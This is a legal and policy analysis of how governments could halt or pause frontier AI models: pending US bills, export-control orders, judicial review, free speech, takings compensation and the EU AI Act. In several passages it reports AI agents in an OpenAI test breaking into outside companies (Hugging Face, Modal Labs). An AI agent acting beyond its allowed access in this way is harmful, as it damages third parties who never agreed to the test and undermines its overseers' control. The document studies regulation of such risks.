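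The Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would let the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence change the threshold as the technology advances, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but developers could no longer tell where it would be by the time they finished a model.

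Lawmakers can also measure size in money. The AI Kill Switch Act is a smaller bill from one Democrat and one Republican. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Read literally, the revenue test would have excluded Fable 5, because it had been on sale for only three days when the government acted.

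A capability test measures what the model can do. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model only over one of those four risks. His November plan would also let the government block training or deployment when abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, according to the Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026). A developer can respond to such a trigger by improving its safeguards, as Anthropic did in June.

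The Kill Switch Act would also let an incident trigger a halt. Companies would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

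Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This high bar protects developers from orders based on a hunch, and Amazon's finding about Fable 5 probably would not have met it. But an official who has to show that a catastrophe is imminent may be able to act only when it's nearly too late.

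### What stops and what keeps running

The MONITOR Act's check comes before release, when no customer depends on the model yet. Refusing release at that point costs the developer future income but breaks no existing contract with users. The SAFE AI Act would also test models before a company uses them internally. The OpenAI breach is a good argument for this earlier test, since a check at release would have come too late.

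The SAFE AI Act would go further still by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow or how many resources go into developing them, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Amodei's speed limit would bar a new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before it sped up work on the next. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that he compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety work.

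Such a wait wouldn't by itself stop a company from selling the model, so the company would lose little income and its customers would have no grounds for complaint. The company would lose research time, though. Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead.

An exemption for safety work would be hard to police, though it seems easy to justify. Research that makes a model more reliable or obedient often also makes it a better product, so a developer could describe plenty of ordinary work as safety research. The evaluators would need to know each project well enough to challenge that description.

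Halting an existing service is a separate matter because customers have built on it. Amodei's June plan would let the government reverse a release as well as block one. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to seek a model's withdrawal or recall, and a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act could include cutting off users. The June order did less damage than it might have because it left Opus 4.8 running. Drafters could guarantee that a halted model's predecessor stays available unless it has the same fault. They could also exempt vetted defenders, much as Lutnick did when he let Mythos 5 return to trusted organisations first.

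### Who decides

All three main bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which also signed the June letter. The department has the testing staff, but its secretary serves the president, and Anthropic was already quarrelling with the administration before June. In his June plan, Amodei asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" but says little about how to provide it. He would at least require officials to consider an outside assessment, which a court or congressional committee could later compare with the order.

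Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would make the decision after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require any AI company worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This would make elected representatives directly accountable for the decision, but lobbyists would also target every charter.

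The bills differ most on who does the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on independent verification organisations. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers, accountable for real-world results, would keep up better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a similar plan, argues that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent. Verifiers competing for so few customers would each have a reason not to be stricter than their rivals, because losing even one customer would hurt their business.

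### How long it lasts, and what the firm can do about it

Executive Order 14409 caps its voluntary review at 30 days. Under a licensing law like MONITOR, by contrast, a model stays off the market until it is approved, so the law needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the regulator misses it. If the regulator is understaffed, treating a missed deadline as approval would let models onto the market without adequate review, while treating it as refusal would block models that no one had judged dangerous.

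The 2023 letter set a minimum length for its pause but no maximum. Amodei's waiting period has a set length that an agency could extend, and his rule on safeguards would presumably hold a model back until they caught up. He says his own company, Anthropic, will likewise postpone training beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress. A company judging itself can leave the standard that vague, but a regulator would have to specify the test and the result that would end the halt. Otherwise, the developer couldn't tell its lenders and customers when to expect the model back.

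The EU has the most developed procedure. Under the AI Act, a provider normally gets at least ten working days to state its case before the Commission acts, except in urgent cases. The Commission can also open talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead of a restriction. Anthropic's settlement in June was similar, except that the halt came before the talks and the company got about 90 minutes' notice. The EU procedure applies only to models on the European market and mostly doesn't cover research and training before release.

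### The case for legitimacy

AI models can harm people who never chose to use them. OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither company had any say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Governments already ground aircraft and withhold drugs for similar reasons, and Amodei's June essay takes the Federal Aviation Administration as its model. The comparison is limited because aviation regulators have decades of crashes to learn from, while an AI regulator would have to judge dangers that mostly haven't happened yet.

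Supporters also claim public support. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Polling also found that 67% think AI is advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. Those answers concern rules in general, and some of the same people would be annoyed to lose a model they use at work.

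Voters also elected a president who opposes strong regulation. Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" after several AI company leaders asked for a slowdown in September. Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A halt law passed despite his opposition would therefore need wide support from both parties, which would remove most doubts about consent.

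Legitimacy also depends on rules that companies can read before they act, which the current arrangement does not provide. The White House has no plans to publish its framework for vetting new models, and only selected companies know the details, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller labs are unhappy about this. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result de facto licensing and notes that outsiders can't tell which models it covers. A statute would at least make the criteria public, so that competitors, customers and judges could read them.

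The administration prefers voluntary commitments. In September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The signatories acknowledged that it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments.

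### Who writes the rules

The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam argued that Amodei's November plan would lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it regulates. He said the big labs can afford many lawyers, will help write the rules, and will then close the market to others. He also complained that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could shut it down. Amodei's June essay addressed the control of officials, but only in a line. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

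The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it would arguably make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is now. This fits the theory of capture, which predicts that a company will campaign for strict rules in public and offer Congress milder ones.

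Other facts count against capture. Size thresholds leave most startups out, so the heaviest duties fall on the companies that asked for them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators wanted to pair the power to block models with an override of state AI laws. By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes a broad override and says that complying with the law should not shield companies from lawsuits. Capture seems a greater danger in the testing than in the text of the current bills, because the regulator or verifier will depend on a few companies for access and expertise.

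### China, open models and lost benefits

In an April 2023 article for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, John Villasenor raised three objections during the first debate over a pause. He argued that a moratorium on training would delay useful technology, would not bind other countries, and would rest on doubtful legal ground in the United States. The legal objection is now slightly weaker, because the government has used export controls to stop two models from one company within hours. But that power falls far short of authority over a whole industry, and the Constitution also limits what the government can do. The other two objections have become more important.

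Amodei puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. A 90-day halt on American labs alone could therefore use up a quarter to a half of the lead, and a halt with each new generation could use up all of it. He proposes slowing China as well by blocking chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He also wants tougher action against distillation, or training a model on another model's output. This would matter because a rival that copies the leader also slows down when the leader does. Thezvi thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself.

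Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the others do, though all might prefer to go slower together. A federal law would solve this among American companies. Solving it between countries would take an agreement, which is why the employees asked for an international effort. Trump argues for lighter rules because of the risk that China will catch up. That risk is a good argument against a long American halt with no plan for China, but a weak one against a short wait that applies only to a model's research use.

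Open-weight models, which anyone can download, create a different gap because a regulator can't recall copies already on other people's computers. Customers of a halted model could switch to one of these, possibly with fewer safeguards. A halt doesn't prevent harm that a freely available model can also do. It makes more sense when the halted model is well ahead, because defenders then have time to prepare before others catch up. Regulators would therefore need to compare each model with what is already available, as Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks would do.

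A pause would now delay or forgo more benefits because models have become more capable. Amodei expects AI to greatly speed up medical research, and a long halt would delay treatments as well as profits. Pause supporters can reply that people can still use existing models, and that a benefit postponed by three months mostly still arrives. This reply is convincing for a short halt on one new model but much less so for a long moratorium, during which patients and companies would go without several generations of improvement.

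Some also fear that a temporary halt will become permanent. Each extension is easy to justify if the danger remains, and officials would take more blame for a disaster after lifting a halt than for the gradual losses from keeping it. Some politicians want a permanent ban from the start. The Ban Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that can match or exceed human abilities, and Casar renewed his call for it after Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The usual protection is a sunset clause, which ends a measure unless lawmakers vote to renew it. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have suspended some state AI laws for three years, with the suspension expiring unless Congress renewed it. Congress's drafters could limit halts on companies in the same way.

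### What enforcement needs

Enforcing a halt on a commercial AI service takes little surveillance, because the model runs in a handful of known data centres and customers notice within minutes when it goes offline. Training is much less visible to the public. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, describes what governments would need, including ways to track AI chips, monitor what they compute, and keep model weights from spreading.

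Amodei's waiting period would be even harder to check. A company could keep using its older models for research, so inspectors would have to distinguish the older models' work from the new model's in a company where AI already writes most of the code. To do that, they would need real access to the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but thezvi reports that the labs have not fully delivered, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that a legally required risk report would stop a company determined to game it.

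Penalties have to exceed what a company gains by disobeying. Defying an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act would cost a company up to $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter, so a developer of that size ordered to stop all sales would lose far more by obeying than by paying the fine. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for ignoring the Commission is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a fifth of its turnover in Europe would lose 3% of its annual turnover in about eight weeks of a European halt. Criminal liability, which backed the June letter, is a stronger deterrent, and so is an order to the cloud providers that run the model.

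The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement works only to the extent that the government's testing center has the people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Models are also getting harder to examine, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The center needs time to expand, and the SAFE AI Act allows 18 months before most of its measures begin. But the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so for well over a year the secretary could halt a model before the center had finished the standards for letting it back on the market.

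## Public law: who may order a halt and when the state must pay

Congress has given no agency a general power to take an AI model off the market. Until one of the pending bills becomes law, an administration that wants a halt must find authority in statutes written for other purposes. The president cannot create that authority himself. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running the country's steel mills, which he had seized during a wartime labour dispute, because no statute allowed it.

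### Whether using a model is an export

The June order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can require licences for exports of goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed regulations, normally by publishing a rule, but it can skip that step by sending an "is informed" letter. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

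The Act allows letters of this kind. Under the text FindLaw reproduces, the commerce secretary may impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export". But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a separate process, which must include a period for public comment. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick's letter cited this provision and a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and named no military-intelligence use. The department's lawyers could fix some of these faults by drafting the next letter differently.

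They would have more trouble with the word "export". Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers model weights the easiest thing to control because they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights stay on the servers, so a control on weights would reach only Anthropic's foreign employees. Customers send a prompt and get back an answer. The rule on foreigners inside the United States requires a release of technology, and the Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.

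The government could reply that repeated use gives the technology away, since a rival can train its own model on the answers. The essay counters that the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of ordinary software as an export, even though programmers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein raises a more promising theory, that individual answers count as controlled technology when they contain information needed to build controlled items such as attack software. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require a finding that Anthropic's filters could not block them reliably, which the company disputes.

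Congress seems to have thought existing law falls short. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House wording appears broad enough to cover access to AI models, while the Senate version covers only rented computing, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The bill had not become law by mid-November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless the Senate acts first.

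On 19 November a new BIS rule began requiring licences for advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority and doubts that the Act supports all of it. If the rule survives a challenge, the government can cite it to defend a wider reading of "export". But the rule still depends on a physical product leaving the country, and serving a model from an American data centre involves no such shipment. The rule also deleted the control list's only entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS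 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so BIS would have to write a new entry or send another letter to restrict a model.

Export law also does not restrict an American who uses a model in the United States. The June order stopped domestic service only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that verified nationality could keep selling to Americans under the same kind of order, so export control is a poor basis for a nationwide moratorium and becomes less suitable as identity checks improve.

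### What a judge could review

Companies can normally challenge a federal agency's decision as unlawful, arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. Export controls are an exception because *Administrative procedure* (U.S. Code, 2024) exempts BIS from the general statutes on rulemaking and judicial review. A company that breaks the rules gets a formal hearing before it has to pay a civil penalty, but few would risk criminal charges to get that hearing.

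A company can still argue only that BIS had no power at all to do what it did, or that it violated the Constitution. The first argument is very hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against a Chinese textile maker that BIS had put on a trade blacklist, because the company could not show a clear departure from the statute. This strict test matters a great deal for the argument about exports. In ordinary cases judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and many would probably prefer the Harvard essay's reading to the government's. Under the stricter test the government may need only a reading that is not plainly wrong, and Rozenshtein, who is critical of the order, already calls the legal framework "facially plausible".

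A constitutional challenge could focus on procedure. In 2014 the same appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to give up its wind farm projects near a Navy site. The court held that Ralls was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence. Anthropic's situation looks similar because the letter it received gave no details of the security concern, but in a real emergency courts let the government act first and hear objections later. A win on this ground would get Anthropic a hearing and some documents but wouldn't end the halt.

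Legion, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for litigators and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued over the June order. It said it had lost its main development tool overnight and called the harm existential, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the complaint as arguing that the order exceeded the export statute and interfered with Legion's contractual right to use Fable 5. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the order a week after the filing and that Legion dropped the case. Future halts that last only weeks will probably also end before a court rules on them.

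### Emergency powers and major questions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury uses it for sanctions, some of which already cover cloud services to Russia. According to the Harvard essay, IEEPA is an even weaker basis for a model halt than export law. It bars controls on "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and might include a model's answers. It is also poorly suited to halting service to Americans, because it focuses on foreign interests.

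The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or a proclaimed threat of war, and it provides for compensation when the government uses or controls them. No president has tried to use this power on an AI service, and a court would have to decide whether a data centre that runs a model is such a facility.

Any attempt to extend an old statute to the whole industry would run into the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power generation away from coal. In February 2026 the Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though tariffs involve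 foreign affairs.

The argument would be strong against a year-long moratorium imposed through export letters, because the statute doesn't mention AI models, BIS spent years saying that it could not regulate cloud services, and Congress has been considering a bill to supply the missing power. It is much weaker against the June order, because that order covered two models from one company and judges are more reluctant to second-guess the executive on specific security threats. The doctrine therefore leaves the government freer to halt one firm than to halt them all, the reverse of what most supporters of a pause want.

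### Free speech

Developers and users could both invoke the First Amendment. Courts have treated computer code as a form of speech since the 1990s, when cryptographers fought export controls on encryption software. Americans also have a right to receive information. If the government stops a model because its output contains information about software flaws, the order looks like a restriction on content, which courts review most strictly.

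The government would answer that working attack code is a tool, and that it is regulating what the tool does. It would also cite the Supreme Court's 2025 TikTok decision, which unanimously upheld a law that forced the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned in the United States, although 170 million Americans used it to speak and to watch. The justices accepted that the law dealt with foreign access to users' data and only incidentally with speech. A halt based on dangerous abilities found in testing would resemble that law. But Congress passed the TikTok law after long hearings, which gave judges a record to defer to, whereas the June letter came with no explanation.

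Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

Retaliation is the free-speech argument that has worked so far. In August a California judge ruled that one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic was unlawful. She found no meaningful threat to national security from the company's products, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she concluded the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the administration's position in contract negotiations. The argument does not depend on whether AI output is speech, because the protected speech was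 Anthropic's own, but it does require evidence of motive. Rozenshtein records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on comparable models, which would have helped Anthropic had it sued over that order.

### Court orders under consumer law

Consumer-protection law applies to service inside the United States, and agencies have used it to remove AI models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, reached a settlement that required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models trained on users' pictures. State attorneys general have similar powers. They must persuade a judge, so the company gets a hearing before the order takes effect and can appeal afterwards, protections Anthropic lacked in June.

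Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its deceptive-practices law and asked the court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September it also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that this motion was still pending in mid-November, and that OpenAI said in response it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Such an order would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed test for alignment.

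The broadest request came on 12 November, when four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's unfair competition law, cite cyberattacks by AI agents, and quote the companies' leaders on the danger of catastrophe.

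Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI harms, and this may be enough, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association suing a health insurer. Winning a freeze would be harder. California judges can decline to use the unfair competition law to settle complex questions of economic policy that belong to the legislature, and a freeze on five national companies is a very large question for one state trial court. Past incidents could more easily justify an order to fix particular practices, such as testing agents without proper isolation, than a ban on new models.

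Plaintiffs who win a preliminary injunction in California, an order that applies until trial, normally have to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses in case the order proves wrong. A realistic bond for these defendants would run to billions of dollars, which no nonprofit could post. If the judge set a low bond, the companies would recover little beyond that amount even if they won. State governments are exempt.

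### When a halt becomes a taking

A company that loses money to a lawful federal halt would sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States, and argue that the government had taken its property. It would first have to identify property other than expected profits, which don't qualify by themselves. Secret model weights probably do, because the Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about Monsanto's pesticide data, that a trade secret can qualify.

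The strongest claims involve property that the government takes for itself or lets others occupy. In 2015 the Court required the government to pay raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop to a government programme. A halt leaves the weights with the developer, so this rule would matter only if officials demanded a copy of them or free computing time as a condition of a licence. In June Anthropic promised computing capacity for joint research, but it would have trouble arguing that a commitment it made in a settlement was a forced transfer.

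A developer might also claim that a halt destroyed all of its model's value. David Lucas bought two beachfront lots in South Carolina for $975,000, and two years later the state banned building on them. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a rule which removes all economic use of land is a taking, unless older law, such as the law of nuisance, already prohibited the use. The Court distinguished land from movable property, whose owners should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only economic use is sale. In 1979 the Court had upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, since the owners could still keep, donate or exhibit them. A model that its developer may not sell is more like the feathers than the land. The developer can also use the model for its own research, so the loss isn't total unless the halt covers internal use.

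Courts therefore decide most claims under the test from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about New York City's refusal to allow an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. They look at the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. The station's owner lost, partly because it could go on running the station as before.

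How a court weighs economic impact depends on what it counts as the property. If it counts Anthropic's whole business, even a year without revenue, about $46 billion at the second-quarter rate, is less than 4% of the $1.3 trillion at which its shares settled. The shares would fall much further if investors expected more halts, but courts have denied compensation even for very large losses in value. In 1915 the Supreme Court denied it to the owner of a Los Angeles brickyard whose land was worth $800,000 for making bricks and $60,000 for anything else. If the court counts only the halted model, the loss could be nearly complete. Courts usually resist dividing property into pieces, and a developer's models share data, staff and code, so the broader view seems more likely.

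Expectations would favour developers only for a short period. President Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, so investors had some reason to rely on free access to the market. Ten days later the government showed that it would use export law anyway. Any model a developer has trained since then carries a known risk. Anthropic had itself asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models.

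The character of the halt could help either side. Courts are reluctant to make the state pay for preventing harm, so a rule that covers every frontier developer and rests on published tests would cost taxpayers the least. An order against one company, over abilities that its rivals' models also have, comes closer to what the takings clause is meant to prevent, which is making a few owners bear a cost that the public should share.

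*Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) is the closest precedent for a pause. A planning agency banned nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. Landowners argued that the state must pay because they had lost all use of their property for that time. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that temporary bans should be judged under the *Penn Central* test, partly because automatic payment would push officials to rush their planning or abandon it. Supporters of an AI moratorium make a similar argument for taking time to write rules. But the Court also suggested that moratoria lasting more than a year deserve special scepticism. The decision also left open whether a 32-month ban could require payment under *Penn Central*, since the landowners had relied on the automatic rule and had not appealed their loss under that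 test.

A developer would have one good way to distinguish the case. The Court reasoned that land recovers its value once the ban ends, but a frontier model doesn't, because newer models overtake it within months. An 18-month halt could use up a model's entire commercial life. The government could reply that the developer keeps the data and methods and can build a successor. No court has ruled on property that loses its value this quickly.

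Pandemic cases suggest how takings claims over short halts would fare. A federal appeals court rejected a claim from a Mississippi tanning salon that had closed for seven weeks in 2020. Landlords have done better against the federal ban on evictions. In 2024 the appeals court for federal claims let their suit go ahead, but its reason was that the ban forced them to let tenants occupy their buildings. The court also rejected the government's argument that it owed nothing because the agency had exceeded its powers in issuing the ban. A developer could therefore argue that an export letter was unlawful without necessarily losing its claim to compensation.

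Timing would be another obstacle. Under a 1985 decision about wetlands, a permit requirement isn't a taking by itself, because the agency may grant the permit. A developer that received an "is informed" letter would therefore have to apply for the licence and wait for a refusal, or a delay that a court considered extraordinary, before claiming a taking. Anthropic's 18 days fell far short of such a delay.

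Customers and suppliers have even weaker claims. During the First World War the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, which destroyed a buyer's valuable contract for some of it. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the buyer nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A claim by Legion for the loss of its contractual right to use Fable 5 would probably fail for the same reason, as would a cloud provider's claim for lost rent.

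### Promises the government made itself

A company with a federal contract can sue for breach without proving a taking. The government's main defence is the sovereign acts doctrine, under which it is not liable as a contract partner for general laws that it passes as a government. The standard example is a man who bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department. Another federal body then banned silk from rail freight, which delayed the delivery, and the price fell. In 1925 the Supreme Court refused him damages because any private seller would have had the same excuse.

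The defence failed in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings-bank crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy institutions to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment. Congress banned that treatment in 1989, and some of the rescuers failed or became insolvent on paper. The Court held the government liable, though no single opinion had a majority. Under the lead opinion, the government had promised to bear the cost of a change in the rules, so Congress could still change them but the government had to pay. Under the same opinion, a law aimed largely at the government's own contracts was not a general act. Four years later, the Court ordered the government to return $156 million to two oil companies after a new statute delayed their offshore drilling plans in breach of their leases.

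A moratorium on all frontier models would probably excuse the government from its contracts to buy access to them. An order against a single supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon would be harder to defend as a general act. The sums are small either way, because federal work accounts for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, and agencies can usually cancel purchases for their own convenience by paying for work already done.

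*Winstar* matters more as a model for future deals. If the government wanted developers to accept a pause, it could promise by contract to cover specified losses, and the developers could enforce that promise. The June settlement contains nothing similar. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls instead of promising to keep the rules stable.

### Foreign investors

Foreigners who own shares in an American developer have the same constitutional protection against takings as Americans. Some can also use investment treaties, which let them bring claims before an international tribunal instead of US courts. Coverage depends on the investor's home country. Investors in Anthropic's 2025 fundraising included Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the Qatar Investment Authority. The US trade agreement with Singapore allows such claims, the current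 agreement with Canada does not, and the United States has no investment treaty in force with Qatar.

An investor with access to treaty arbitration would argue that the halt amounted to indirect expropriation or unfair treatment. Under recent US treaties, non-discriminatory rules to protect public welfare are expropriation only in rare cases. In 2005 a tribunal rejected a claim by the Canadian company Methanex over California's ban on a petrol additive, reasoning that such a ban requires no compensation unless the government had made specific commitments to the investor. The Singapore agreement also exempts measures that a government itself considers necessary for its essential security, which would cover most halts like June's. The unfair-treatment claim is better suited to an order issued without notice, reasons or a hearing, but the security exception applies to that claim too.

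The United States has never lost an investment treaty case. In 2024 a tribunal dismissed a $15 billion claim over the cancelled Keystone XL pipeline without ruling on the merits, because the cancellation came after the relevant treaty had ended.

### The European Union

The power to order a halt is clearer in the European Union, where the AI Act expressly lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer would therefore mostly argue about whether a measure was justified. EU law requires proportionality, meaning that a measure must suit its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. If a new filter would remove the danger, a full withdrawal should fail this test. The developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and can ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

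Compensation is about as hard to get in the European Union as in the United States. The Union must pay for damage from an unlawful act only if the institution responsible seriously breached a rule that protects individuals. The French company Schneider Electric sought about €1.7 billion after the Commission wrongly blocked its merger, but recovered only a tiny part of that sum.

Compensation is harder to get for lawful acts. In 2008 the Court of Justice rejected a claim by FIAMM, an Italian battery maker that had paid extra US duties because of a trade dispute over the EU's banana rules, holding that EU law does not currently make the Union liable for lawful legislation. A Commission order against one model isn't legislation, so the ruling doesn't quite cover it, but earlier judgments that discussed liability for lawful acts awarded nothing either. The Court also decided in 2003 that governments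 could order the destruction of diseased farmed fish without compensating the owners. National law can be more generous, as it was to the German nuclear operators whose reactors the government closed early.

### Settled law and open questions

American courts have settled that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, that a business closed for a few weeks on safety grounds has little chance of compensation, and that the government must pay when it breaks a contractual promise to bear the cost of a rule change. A lender to a data centre can rely on these points but should not count on compensation arriving in time to meet a loan payment. The Tahoe landowners lost in the Supreme Court 18 years after filing suit, and the rescuers of the savings banks waited seven years after Congress changed the rules just to establish that the government was liable.

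No court has decided whether remote use of a model is an export, whether a general-purpose model's answers are protected speech, or whether a state judge can freeze an entire industry's development under consumer law. Nobody has litigated whether the relevant property in a compensation claim is one model or the whole company, or how to value a model that would have been obsolete by the time the halt ended. A halt of a few weeks will probably leave these questions open, because the parties will settle first, as they did in June. A halt of a year or more would give developers time to bring a serious case and losses large enough to justify one, and the government would have to defend the halt without a favorable precedent on property that becomes obsolete this quickly.

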